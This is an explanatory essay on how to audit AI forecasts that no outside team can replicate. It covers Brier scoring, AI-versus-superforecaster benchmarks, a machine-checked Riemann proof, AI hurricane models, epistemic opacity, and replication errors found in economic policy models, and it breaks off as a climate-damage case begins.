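# Auditing AI forecasts that no outside team can replicate

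## What forecasts are and how good AI forecasters have become

An AI forecaster is a computer system, today nearly always built around a large language model, that assigns probabilities to events whose outcomes nobody knows yet. On some kinds of question, these systems have recently matched the best human forecasters. Auditing a forecast means examining it independently of its maker, in a way that could find a material error and show it to other people. Outside researchers have audited the economic models that governments use to judge policy, mostly by replication: they run the model again, change its data or assumptions, or rebuild it from scratch. Replication might not work for a forecaster far better than any human team, because a team that cannot match a forecast presumably cannot rebuild it either, and it is unclear how else anyone could audit the forecast.

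### Probabilities and how to score them

A forecast is a stated probability, or a probability distribution, for an event or quantity not yet known. "There is a 70% chance that inflation falls below 3% by June" is a forecast, but "Inflation may well fall" is not, because no outcome would count against it. A single outcome hardly counts against the 70% forecast either, because events with a 30% chance happen often, so researchers score forecasters over many questions.

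The usual measure for yes-or-no questions is the Brier score. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) defines it as (f − o)², where f is the forecast and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The score for a set of questions is the average of the individual scores. A perfect forecaster scores 0, one who always answers 50% scores 0.25, and one who is always certain of the wrong answer scores 1.

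Three US Senate races from November 2026 show the arithmetic. Good Judgment sells the forecasts of "superforecasters", people who did exceptionally well in earlier forecasting tournaments. On Polymarket, a prediction market, traders buy and sell contracts on events, and the price serves as a probability. The percentages below are the chances that Good Judgment and Polymarket gave the Democrat in each race on the day before the vote. They come from Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026). All three Democrats won.

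| Race | Superforecasters | Squared error | Polymarket | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iowa | 52% | 0.230 | 43% | 0.325 |
| Ohio | 85% | 0.023 | 74% | 0.068 |
| Michigan | 84% | 0.026 | 75% | 0.063 |
| Average (Brier score) | | 0.093 | | 0.152 |

Most of both scores comes from Iowa, because squaring gives large errors more weight. The three-race comparison also makes the superforecasters look too good. Polymarket came closer in Maine and Nebraska, and the gap was much narrower over all 16 races that Good Judgment scored (0.086 against 0.101), with one race still undecided.

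The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they truly believe. Suppose a forecaster believes an event has probability p and reports f. The expected score is p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f², which rearranges to (f − p)² + p(1 − p). The report doesn't affect the second term, and the first is zero only when f = p, so reporting anything else raises the expected score, and lower scores are better. Some plausible-looking alternatives lack this property. In *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds give the example of a linear score, which equals the probability assigned to whatever happened, so higher is better. A forecaster who believes an event is 70% likely and says so has an expected score of 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. Saying 100% instead raises it to 0.70, so the rule rewards exaggeration.

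Calibration is a separate quality. A forecaster is calibrated if the events given probability p happen in a fraction p of cases, so that it rains on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes a study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* that covered about a million resolved questions and contracts from four platforms. Collective forecasts generally matched event rates in the 12 domains, with systematic bias in some highly consequential areas. But a forecaster can be calibrated without being able to tell which events are more likely than others. In a tournament that the forecasting platform Metaculus ran in spring 2026, 33% of the yes-or-no questions resolved as yes. A forecaster who answered 33% to all of them would have been perfectly calibrated, with a Brier score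 of about 0.22.

All of this applies to forecasts of events, but the economic models that governments consult usually project what would follow if a policy were adopted. A finance ministry might project that a payroll tax cut would leave employment 0.4% higher after five years than it would be without the cut. If parliament rejects the cut, the projection can't be scored. If parliament passes it, statisticians can measure employment with the cut but not without it, so they can't observe the difference that the ministry projected. The projection could still be sound if an unrelated recession made employment fall. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) makes a related distinction between traditional questions, conditional ones (how likely is a crash if the Democrats win?) and causal ones (would their winning make a crash more likely?). The scores reported below are all for traditional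 questions.

### How an AI forecaster works

AI forecasters combine a language model with search, because the model alone has little information about the past week, and with a prompt that makes it reason in the order a forecaster would. Metaculus runs a set of standard bots whose prompt is about 30 lines long. The prompt includes the question, the exact criteria for resolving it and a summary of recent news. The model then has to write down how much time is left, what happens if nothing changes, one scenario that ends in No, one that ends in Yes, and finally a percentage. Each bot does this five times and submits an aggregate of the five answers.

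The repetition matters because single answers are unstable. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from the investment firm Bridgewater in which several agents, each a copy of a model with its own access to a news search, research the same question independently. Their answers can differ widely because one agent misses a key article, another uses the wrong historical base rate, and the model's output is partly random. A simple average of the forecasts was hard to beat. When the team had a language model read all the forecasts and settle on a number, accuracy fell because the model gave too much weight to outliers. Accuracy improved when a supervisor agent identified where the forecasts disagreed, ran further searches on those points, and only then produced a combined figure.

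The last step in that system is a statistical correction. Alur and colleagues found that language models' forecasts are too close to 50%, giving perhaps 60% where 85% would be right. They correct this with Platt scaling, which in its simplest form multiplies the log-odds of the forecast by a constant greater than one. Doubling the log-odds, for instance, turns 60% into 69% and 90% into 99%. Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, asked two leading teams for their methods. One, the startup Cassi AI, skips the correction because it found current models already broadly well calibrated. Its system breaks the question into sub-questions, retrieves and filters recent material, collects forecasts from more than one model and uses a further model to weigh the reasoning. On questions taken from prediction platforms, it also compares its answer with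 the market price and reconsiders if the two are far apart. The other, Elon Musk's company xAI, tied with Cassi AI using a much simpler system. It gave its Grok model search tools and a programming environment, generated eight forecasts and averaged them.

Builders call the code around the model a scaffold. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports a Metaculus estimate that a good scaffold helps as much as nine months of progress in the underlying models. Alexander's estimate in November 2026 was about six months. On either estimate, general-purpose models soon reach the level that the specialised systems had.

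### Results against the best humans

Two long-running comparisons carry most of the evidence. ForecastBench, a project of the Forecasting Research Institute, releases a fresh set of questions every two weeks, all about events that have not happened yet, so no model can have seen the answers in training. Some are "market" questions from prediction platforms. The rest are "dataset" questions that software generates from statistical series, such as whether the number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10% by a given date. In the first round, in 2024, the humans won easily. Karger and colleagues surveyed members of the public and took the median of their forecasts on each question. The best models did only about as well as that combined forecast, and the superforecasters' median beat the top model with a p-value below 0.001. (The p-value is the chance of a gap at least that large if the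 two sides were in fact equally good.)

AI systems caught up with superforecasters on ForecastBench sooner than the benchmark's own trend line implied. In March 2026, Kučinskas and colleagues extrapolated from about two years of results and projected parity in May 2027, with a 95% interval that began in April 2026, but parity came in July 2026. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, the leading system, Cassi's, was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecaster median (p = 0.41), as were entries from xAI (p = 0.15 and 0.16) and Google DeepMind (p = 0.14). AI systems had already drawn level on dataset questions in May, which is less surprising because those questions reward looking up many numbers. Market questions more often require judgment about one-off events, and in July Cassi's system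 became the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters on them.

By autumn the best AI systems nearly matched superforecasters. *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (Harford, 2026) gives scores of 68.9 for superforecasters, 68.8 for the best specialised AI systems, 62.8 for ordinary people and a little over 61 for language models with no special tuning. These scores use the institute's Brier Index, calculated as (1 − √Brier score) × 100. Perfect foresight scores 100, and always saying 50% scores 50. The best forecasters of either kind are therefore still far from perfect. A forecaster would score 68.9 by giving a 68.9% chance to everything that happened and a 31.1% chance to everything that did not.

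The index's inventors first described it as strictly proper, like the Brier score. A reader pointed out that on a single question it reduces to the linear score, which rewards exaggerated forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute conceded the error, which doesn't affect the ranking of forecasters. Index values also change over time, because the leaderboard updates nightly as questions resolve. The superforecasters went from 70.6 in March to 68.9 in October without making any new forecasts, so only figures from the same date are comparable.

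The main weakness of the comparison is that the institute last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024. They and today's systems have therefore answered different questions, and comparing them requires a statistical adjustment for difficulty. The institute warns that this "grows less reliable over time", and it planned a new round of human forecasts for fall 2026.

Metaculus compares bots with professional forecasters directly. Each season it picks ten professionals, the Pros, based on their past record and has them answer a sample of the questions that the bots get. In spring 2026 the Pros had three days for each question, while the bots forecast in the last hour and a half, without seeing the Pros' answers. Metaculus chooses the ten best bots by their scores on the questions the Pros don't answer, then compares the two teams' combined forecasts. For a yes-or-no question that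 resolves as yes, the head-to-head score is 100 × ln(bot team's probability ÷ Pro team's probability), so a negative score means that the Pros gave the actual outcome a higher probability. The figures below combine results from *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) with the summer results from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on December 1.

| Season | Bot team's average score against the Pros | Uncertainty |
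|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | 95% interval −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | two-sided p = 0.935 |

If the Pros gave 80% to an outcome that happened and the bots gave it about 65%, the bots score −20. At a score of −0.26, the bots would have given it 79.8%. The bots made no visible progress for a year, then closed nearly the whole gap within the three seasons after mid-2025.

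Pros and bots may still differ in skill despite the p-value of 0.935. In spring, when the estimate was almost as close, the interval still allowed for a Pro lead of nearly five points, which is the difference between forecasts of 80% and 76%, or a bot lead of about half that. Metaculus likewise says that the 99 questions behind its spring result are too few to establish equality. The best individual humans also seem to keep an edge over the best individual bots. In summer, Pros took the top four places on a combined leaderboard, though in spring they had held nine of the top ten. The bots' strength lies in a select few, since a team of all 274 summer entrants scored −12.08.

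Alexander went further in November, writing that AI forecasters "now equal or beat top human performance" on traditional questions. Both comparisons support "equal", but the evidence for "beat" is weaker. It includes results from the Metaculus Cup, a contest that mixes humans and bots. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, De Neufville (2026) counted bots in five of the top ten places there in August, including first. De Neufville works with one of the competing AI firms but still likens such results to exhibition matches. The Forecasting Research Institute says its own numbers are more consistent with parity than with outperformance.

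The evidence also covers only the near future. Every question in the spring Metaculus tournament resolved within about five months. ForecastBench includes questions with horizons of up to ten years, but it began in 2024, so none of its three-year questions can have resolved yet. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* notes that the resolved questions lean towards the shortest horizons. Good Judgment sells human forecasts and so has an interest in saying this, but ForecastBench's start date supports the claim.

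Parity on short-run questions is therefore about as well established as the available samples allow, leaving aside for now what such scores can prove. Neither comparison has yet shown a superhuman forecaster, meaning a system reliably more accurate than the best human forecasters and teams on the questions at issue. Such a system may be coming, though, and the trend in the last three rows of the Metaculus table is a reason to start working now on how to audit one.

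## What it means to audit a forecast

An auditor must be able to find errors in a forecast and show them to others. An error is a fault in the data, calculation or reasoning that moves the forecast away from what the evidence supports. A surprising outcome is not itself an error. If a forecaster misreads a table and gives 70% where the evidence supports 40%, the forecast contains an error even if the event happens. An error is material if it is large enough to change a decision. For example, a finance ministry might expect a payroll tax cut to raise employment by 0.4%. An error wouldn't matter if correcting it lowered the estimate to 0.39%, but one that reduced the estimate to zero when corrected might change the vote in parliament.

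An economist who finds a column missing from the ministry's spreadsheet, and can point to it, has audited the 0.4% figure. Merely distrusting the figure isn't an audit, because a hunch gives nobody else a reason to doubt it. An audit may also find nothing, which is reassuring only to the extent that the audit would probably have found an error if there had been one.

### Ways to examine a forecast

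| Method | What the auditor does | What the auditor must have | Errors it can find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun | Executes the same model on the same inputs and compares the results | The code, the data and a machine to run them | Published figures that the model does not in fact produce |
| Reanalysis | Changes the data or the specification to see whether the result holds | The same, plus enough understanding to choose sensible changes | Omitted data; results that hang on one doubtful choice |
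| Reconstruction from a description | Builds the model again from the written method | A full description, the data and the skill to carry it out | Coding mistakes; steps that the makers did not disclose |
| Reconstruction from the evidence | Forecasts the same thing without using the original method | The evidence, and skill close to the forecaster's | Bad assumptions; overlooked evidence |
| Reading an explanation | Examines the stated reasons for the forecast | Reasons that really produced the number | False facts; faulty inferences |
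| Checking against outcomes | Scores past forecasts | Forecasts recorded in advance, and many known outcomes | Miscalibration and low accuracy, without their causes |

A rerun takes little effort, but it repeats any mistake in the code. Reconstruction can catch such mistakes, but if the rebuilt forecast differs from the original, the difference alone doesn't show which team made the mistake. The two teams have to compare their steps to find out, which is hard if only one of them can describe its own.

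An explanation isn't an audit by itself, because it comes from the forecaster. A language model can also write a persuasive rationale that played no part in producing its forecast. And an auditor can detect a problem without an explanation. If a rerun gives 0.2% where the ministry published 0.4%, something is wrong whatever the ministry's reasons were.

Checking forecasts against outcomes mostly reveals faults in a forecaster, and seldom in a particular forecast. A poor Brier score over 200 questions is evidence that something is wrong, but it doesn't identify which forecasts contained errors.

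### The argument in five premises

The worry about superhuman forecasters can be put as an argument:

1. Policy forecasts contain material errors that their makers miss.
2. Outsiders catch these errors by replication.
3. Replication needs people who are able to reconstruct the work.
4. Nobody could reconstruct the work of a superhuman forecaster.
5. Nothing else does the same job as replication.

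So nobody would catch a superhuman forecaster's errors.

The evidence for premises 1 and 2 comes from economic models built by people, in which outsiders have repeatedly found serious mistakes. Applying this evidence to a superhuman forecaster assumes that the system would make material errors too. It probably would, since a system could beat every human team on average and still rely on a corrupted data series for one important question. But its errors might be rarer, in which case the lack of an audit would do less harm than it does today.

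Premise 3 is too strong, because anyone with the code and data can do a rerun. It is most plausible for reconstruction, and for reanalysis where choosing a sensible change takes real understanding.

Premise 4 is nearly true by definition if "reconstruct" means rebuilding forecasts from the evidence alone. A human team that could reliably do that would be as accurate as the system, so the system wouldn't be superhuman. If "reconstruct" means following a description of the steps, the premise is much less certain, because people can often check work they could not have produced, such as a completed sudoku. The premise then depends largely on whether a forecast can come with steps that people can check.

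Premise 5 is a universal claim, so a single counterexample would refute it. Mathematics and meteorology both offer candidates.

### A proof too long to read

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with Claude, the company's AI. Maier notes in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the release consisted of a four-page note and source code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs, with no paper. The code was 17 million lines long, so someone reading a line every second, day and night, would need more than six months to read it all, even without checking whether any line was right.

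Nobody had to read the proof to check it, because Lean has a kernel, a comparatively small program that tests whether each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules of logic. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), published the day after the release, dozens of people compiled the code and obtained the same exported proof. Several checkers, some by third parties and in different programming languages, then accepted that export. Two of the checkers have themselves been formally proved, relative to set theory, never to accept a false proof.

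Experts still had to read the few lines of Lean at the end and confirm that they express the Riemann hypothesis, because a flawless proof of the wrong statement is useless. Those lines belong to Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and are older than the proof. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes the project that produced them. Alpöge and Claude therefore couldn't have worded the statement to suit their proof. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem they had proved was the one in Mathlib.

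Outsiders could also run the whole audit themselves. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes doing so on servers at the University of Waterloo. All 175,187 files compiled, and a second, independently written kernel found no errors in the 1,484,729 declarations on which the results depend. Rubinstein ran the checks with Claude Code, made by the company whose AI had helped find the proof. This did not seriously weaken the audit's independence, because the verdict came from the kernels rather than from Claude, and Rubinstein published the scripts so that anyone could repeat the run.

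The audit showed mathematicians that the proof was correct well before they could explain how it worked. Rubinstein's human-readable guide to the proof, a 265-page draft written with the help of three AI systems, still reduced the hypothesis to thirteen assumptions that it did not prove outright.

This counts against premise 5, since the checkers work through the proof as a referee would, but more thoroughly. Proof checking doesn't carry over easily to forecasts. A kernel can test a proof because mathematicians agree on the rules each step must obey, but there are no agreed rules for getting from the evidence to "70%". A program could confirm that the ministry's 0.4% follows from its assumptions about how employers respond to taxes, but it couldn't confirm the assumptions themselves. Computer scientists have designed interactive proofs, in which a weak checker questions a much stronger prover,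 and some researchers hope to extend the idea to problems that lack formal rules.

### A hurricane model that nobody can explain

Meteorologists rely on a cyclone model that they cannot reconstruct or fully understand. Google DeepMind trained the model, a neural network, on nearly 20 terabytes of atmospheric data and the records of nearly 5,000 storms. On average, its three-day forecasts are as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts, according to Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026). Google DeepMind says that how the model does this with such coarse data is an "open research question". James Franklin, formerly a branch chief at the US National Hurricane Center, told Michigan Public (2025) that AI models of this sort find patterns "that a person could not extract on their own". In Meszaros's *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (2026),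 the meteorologist Michael Lowry says "We don't know why they might get a forecast right", or why they might get one wrong.

The trust comes largely from scoring. Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Verification Report*, set out how the center does it. Every six hours, forecasters predict each storm's position and strength at eight times from 12 to 120 hours ahead. After the season, staff compare the predictions with the "best track", a reconstruction of where the storm went and how strong it was. Track error is the distance between the two positions, and skill measures the improvement over a baseline:

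skill (%) = 100 × (baseline error − forecast error) ÷ baseline error

For storm tracks, the baseline is a simple model that uses past storms and the current storm's motion but no data on the state of the atmosphere. Comparing forecasts with this baseline corrects for seasons in which storms are unusually easy to predict. In 2025 the center's official Atlantic forecasts missed by an average of 53.4 nautical miles at 48 hours. Their skill was 72%, meaning their average error was 72% smaller than the baseline's, so the baseline must have missed by about 190 nautical miles.

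That year the center issued 240 forecasts for the Atlantic and 298 for the eastern Pacific. The DeepMind model's track forecasts slightly beat the official ones up to 72 hours ahead in the Atlantic, and beat them from 48 to 120 hours ahead in the eastern Pacific. These totals overstate the number of independent forecasts, because successive forecasts of one storm tend to err together and the Atlantic had only 13 named storms. But the result has held up, and Lowry reports in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (2026) that through September 6, 2026 the model's track errors at five days were as much as 30% smaller than the center's.

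On storm tracks, then, the model is a fair approximation to a superhuman forecaster. Its comparison with official forecasters is imperfect because they consult the model, which improves their scores, and deliberately give up some accuracy to keep their forecasts from changing sharply between updates.

Scoring has also caught a material error that nobody found by reconstruction. In 2025 a rival AI model from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts predicted storm tracks very well but badly underestimated how strong storms would become. Lowry describes its strength forecasts as worse than a simple climatology. In August 2026 its developers introduced a correction that cut the error by a factor of three in backtests on the 2025 season. People deciding whether to evacuate a coast need to know about such a fault, and anyone could demonstrate it by comparing the forecasts with the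 storms.

It is less clear whether the scorers of the DeepMind model are independent. Cangialosi and Martinez co-wrote the laboratory's paper on the model, as did Franklin, who supplied the 2026 scores that Lowry reports. Public data and code make up for much of this. The National Hurricane Center (2026) publishes the errors of individual official forecasts back to 1970, and Google DeepMind has released the model's code and weights, the learned numbers that determine its output. An outsider could rerun the model on old storms and redo much of the comparison.

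Forecasters also look beyond the record. In eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026), Dan Brown, the center's operations chief, says individual models can "wildly flip" from one run to the next. Specialists blend several models and use live aircraft and satellite data to judge the storm's current state. A bad five-day forecast often starts to look bad within a day, while there is still time to change the warning.

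### A sealed forecast for 2060

Suppose a government asks an AI system how likely its state pension fund is to run out of money in 2060, and the system answers 4%. The system is sealed, so nobody outside can see its code, evidence or reasoning, and it takes no further questions. If the evidence supports 20%, the error is material, because a government facing that risk might raise contributions now.

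Outsiders can check the Riemann proof step by step and score the hurricane model against frequent outcomes, but they can do neither with the sealed system. Waiting until 2060 would hardly help. The fund will probably survive whether its chance of failure is 4% or 20%, and survival is only 1.2 times as likely under the 4% forecast as under the 20% one (0.96 ÷ 0.80). Failure would be five times as likely under the 20% forecast, but by then the money would be gone. If the system gave a 4% chance to each of a hundred separate events whose true chance was 20%, the mistake would be plain, because about 20 of them would happen instead of the predicted four.

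If the system were unsealed, auditors could rerun it, change its inputs and look for false statements in its reasoning. But they still couldn't test each step against agreed rules, and they wouldn't know the outcome for decades. Real AI forecasters are easier to examine than this one, since most write out some reasoning and can be asked any number of questions. However open the forecaster is, though, nobody can check a forecast about 2060 against the outcome until then.

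### Opacity and reliability

Philosophers of science encountered a version of this problem in computer simulations before modern AI. Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if that person doesn't know all the elements of it that matter to whether the result is justified. The process is essentially opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all. A badly documented spreadsheet is opaque only until someone documents it, but a simulation with trillions of steps is permanently opaque to every human being.

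Outsiders have audited both the 17-million-line proof and the hurricane model, even though people can't follow either one. Opacity therefore can't be what makes the sealed forecast impossible to audit. Premise 4 comes close to the claim that a superhuman forecaster would be essentially opaque to people, but that alone wouldn't show that nobody can check its forecasts.

Critics have also attacked the concept of opacity itself. The philosopher Julian Newman holds that opacity is a symptom of poor software engineering, since well-designed programs have a modular structure that makes errors easier to find and fix. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, reply that good engineering also creates some opacity by deliberately hiding lower-level details from programmers. Modular design helps even less with a neural network, because the network's internal structure comes from training rather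 than from a programmer's design.

San Pedro argues in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity* that opacity comes in degrees, and the Riemann proof supports this. Five days after the original release, a team at Anthropic working with Claude posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than 1/200 the length of the original. Claus Beisbart also treats opacity as a matter of degree, but measures it by how hard it is for people to know and understand why a method produces its outcomes. By that measure, a shorter proof could still be very opaque if its ideas were strange enough.

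*Explaining Epistemic Opacity* (Alvarado, 2021) raises the objection that matters most in practice. It argues that some opacity in simulations and machine learning does not come from the limitations of the person examining them. If so, better auditors or more time wouldn't remove it.

Durán and Formanek argue that the results of a large simulation can be trustworthy even though people cannot survey its every step. Their view, computational reliabilism, is that a researcher is justified in believing a simulation's result if the simulation is reliable, meaning it yields trustworthy results most of the time. They adapt the idea from the philosopher Alvin Goldman, who compares a reliable process to a good espresso machine. One good cup might be luck, but if a reliable machine made it, the next cup will probably be good too.

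They name four sources of evidence that a simulation is reliable:

- verification, which tests whether the program correctly implements the mathematical model, and validation, which tests whether the model fits the world
- robustness analysis, which looks for results that hold across differently built models
- a history of successful and unsuccessful use
- expert knowledge, which they rate as rather weak on its own.

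The Riemann proof has exceptionally strong verification. The hurricane model has validation, a history of use, and experts who watch it closely. The sealed forecaster has none of these four, so it is rightly the troubling case by the standard of computational reliabilism, whereas opacity alone didn't single it out.

Trusting a simulation because it passed a reliable test requires a reason to trust the test, and that reason needs support too. Durán and Formanek demand reasons for trusting each test, and concede that they cannot say where the chain ends. In practice it can end in something quite reliable. The chain for the proof ends in set theory, several independent programs and the hardware they run on. The chain for the hurricane model ends in observations of where storms went, though even the best track involves some subjective smoothing.

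Another difficulty is that reliability belongs to a process, but an auditor often wants to know about a single result. A forecaster that is right most of the time can still have used the wrong data for the pension fund. Durán and Formanek allow for such errors, but their account gives no method for finding one in a particular forecast. Their account also has to be adapted for forecasts, because they define reliability by the share of beliefs that turn out true, and a 4% forecast doesn't turn out true or false. Calibration and accuracy over many questions have to replace truth in the definition.

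The hardest problem is to say which process is supposed to be reliable, which epistemologists call the generality problem. The European weather model, for example, was excellent at predicting where storms would go but worse than climatology at predicting how strong the same storms would be, so whether it was reliable depended on the question. Similarly, an AI forecaster with a superb record on events a few months away may or may not be using the same process, in the relevant sense, when it gives a probability for 2060.

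## Errors that outsiders found in economic models used for policy

Five cases from economics are relevant to the argument's first two premises, that the makers of policy forecasts miss material errors and that outsiders catch them by replication. None involves AI, and not all of the work was strictly forecasting. In two cases, economists estimated a relationship from past data, and other people used the estimate to predict a policy's effects.

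### Social Security and private saving

In 1974 Martin Feldstein, a Harvard economist, estimated that Social Security, the US public pension system, had cut personal saving by half. People who expect a pension have less reason to save, and Social Security spends workers' contributions on current pensions instead of investing them, so the country could end up with less capital. But a pension also lets people retire earlier, which gives them a reason to save more, so theory alone can't settle the net effect.

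Feldstein constructed a yearly series for "social security wealth", the present value of the benefits that the working-age population could expect, and estimated how much consumption rose with it. The coefficient was 0.021, meaning that each extra dollar of this wealth reduced saving by 2.1 cents. The result contributed to a long debate about whether the pension system was reducing American investment.

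Dean Leimer and Selig Lesnoy, economists at the Social Security Administration, found the error when they tried to reconstruct Feldstein's series, as they recount in *Social Security and Private Saving*. Their employer had an interest in the answer, but it also administered the benefit rules that the series had to reflect. In *Social Security, Induced Retirement, and Aggregate Capital Accumulation* (1980), Feldstein attributed the mistake to the programmer who had converted the specification into Fortran. In the part that handled benefits for surviving spouses, the program did not reset a starting value each year, so the series grew too fast. By 1974 it was 37% too large, equivalent to an extra 1.9% of growth a year from 1957.

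Six years had passed since the study was published. Feldstein had updated it in 1978 with better national accounts and three more years of data, and the result seemed to hold because the update used the same faulty series. Three other economists had also used the series, and rerunning the program would have repeated the mistake.

The table gives the coefficients from Feldstein's 1980 correction, with standard errors in brackets. All of them use the improved national accounts.

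| Data up to | Original series | Programming error corrected | Corrected, and allowing for a 1972 law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 0.024 (0.009) | 0.015 (0.010) | |
| 1974 | 0.025 (0.009) | 0.011 (0.010) | 0.017 (0.008) |
| 1976 | | 0.002 (0.011) | 0.018 (0.009) |

Correcting the program cut the coefficient by more than a third with data up to 1971 and by more than half with data up to 1974. Feldstein and his critics, Lesnoy and Leimer, both got 0.011 for the longer period. Lesnoy and Leimer put the probability of getting a coefficient that large by chance, if the true effect were zero, at about 30%, while Feldstein put it below 15%. The two figures are consistent because Feldstein counted only positive chance results, and his critics also counted negative ones of the same size.

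Feldstein kept his conclusion by changing the series again. In 1972 Congress had raised benefits by 20% and tied them to prices, which the corrected series didn't reflect. Once he allowed for the law, the coefficient rose to 0.017, and he calculated that Social Security had reduced saving in 1976 by $55 billion, when actual private saving was $95 billion. The change is reasonable on its face, but he had not made it in his 1978 update, which also used data through 1974. At the time of that update, the series supported his conclusion without the change.

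Lesnoy and Leimer objected that nobody knows what benefits workers expected. Feldstein had originally assumed that all workers, past and present, expected the same ratio of benefits to income forever. They tried other assumptions, such as workers expecting the current ratio to last, and found that the estimated effect depended on the assumption and on the period studied. The corrected coefficient for 1947 to 1974 alone was −0.060, which would mean that Social Security increased saving. Taken literally, it also implies that Americans' personal saving in 1974 would have been negative without Social Security, and Lesnoy and Leimer warned readers not to give the number much weight.

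They concluded in 1985 that the historical data did not support Feldstein's claim and that the evidence of all kinds was inconclusive. The reconstruction showed that the computer program was wrong, which Feldstein accepted at once, but it could not determine how Social Security affects saving, because that depends on expectations that nobody recorded.

### Public debt and economic growth

In *Growth in a Time of Debt* (2010), the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff grouped years by the size of each country's public debt. Among 20 advanced economies since 1946, growth averaged 2.8% a year when debt was between 60% and 90% of GDP, and −0.1% when it was higher. Reinhart based her testimony to the US Senate Budget Committee on these findings. Paul Ryan's 2013 House budget plan cited the paper as its only evidence on how high debt affects growth, and called that evidence "conclusive".

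Reinhart and Rogoff had posted historical data for each country, but not a guide to which series, years and methods they had used. In *Does High Public Debt Consistently Stifle Economic Growth?*, Herndon, Ash and Pollin (2013) report that they couldn't reproduce the published averages from the public data. Their first results were close to those they later published as correct, but they couldn't yet tell why Reinhart and Rogoff's figures differed. Reinhart and Rogoff then gave them the working spreadsheet, which let them nearly reproduce those figures and see how they had been calculated.

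The economist Dean Baker had asked Reinhart for the data in 2010. Rogoff later said that Reinhart did not reply because the email was insulting, and that she didn't point Baker to the data already online. The spreadsheet error came to light in April 2013, about three years after the paper appeared.

A spreadsheet formula behind "Growth in a Time of Debt" averaged rows 30 to 44 instead of rows 30 to 49, which left out Australia, Austria, Belgium, Canada and Denmark, the first five countries alphabetically in the dataset. Herndon and colleagues also found that "Growth in a Time of Debt" omitted early post-war years for Australia, Canada and New Zealand, although the spreadsheet had data for them. The full data contain 110 country-years with debt above 90% of GDP, but the published average used only 71. When Herndon and colleagues restored the missing data and gave every country-year equal weight,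 average growth in the high-debt group was 2.2% instead of −0.1%.

The five missing countries account for only about 0.3 points of that 2.3-point difference. Most of it comes from the omitted years in combination with the weighting. Reinhart and Rogoff first averaged each country's high-debt years and then averaged the countries, so a country with one such year counted as much as a country with nineteen. The United Kingdom had 19 high-debt years, with average growth of 2.4%. In their data New Zealand had one, 1951, with growth of −7.6%. If these were the only two countries, the methods would give:

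- by country: (2.4 − 7.6) ÷ 2 = −2.6%
- by year: (19 × 2.4 − 7.6) ÷ 20 = 1.9%

Neither method is simply a mistake. Weighting by year treats 19 years in one country as 19 separate pieces of evidence, although a country's growth in one year is related to its growth in the next. Herndon and colleagues acknowledge this, but object that weighting by country ignores how many years of data each country has, and that Reinhart and Rogoff never justified it.

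The dispute over weighting would have mattered much less with complete data. Growth in New Zealand's four omitted years was 7.7%, 11.9%, −9.9% and 10.8%, and restoring them raises the country's average growth in high-debt years from −7.6% to 2.6%. If an auditor had made only that change, keeping the spreadsheet error and the weighting by country, the average for the seven remaining countries would have risen from −0.1% to about 1.4%. The gap between the two weighting methods for those countries would have shrunk from about 1.7 points to about 0.4.

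Rogoff (2013), in *FAQ on Herndon, Ash and Pollin's Critique*, admitted the coding error but called its effect minor, which is fair if he meant only the five countries it left out. He defended weighting by country as normal in international finance, and said that he and Reinhart had left out data they still doubted. They had later found a probable transcription error in the standard source for New Zealand's early post-war growth. He also complained that the critics had singled out one of four estimates. The other three, including the median that the original paper favoured, were close to the critics' figure, as was the 2.3% in his and Reinhart's longer 2012 paper.

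Rogoff's reply shows that he and Reinhart could have made a milder claim, one that is consistent with the corrected figures. In the critics' own results, growth averages 2.2% when debt is above 90% of GDP and 3.2% when it is just below. But growth no longer falls below zero, and correcting the spreadsheet could not establish whether debt slows growth or slow growth adds to debt.

### Climate damage in central banks' scenarios

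In April 2024, Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK) projected in *Nature* that climate change would make world income about 19% lower by 2050 than it would otherwise be. With high emissions, they projected a 62% loss by 2100, about three times what similar studies had found.

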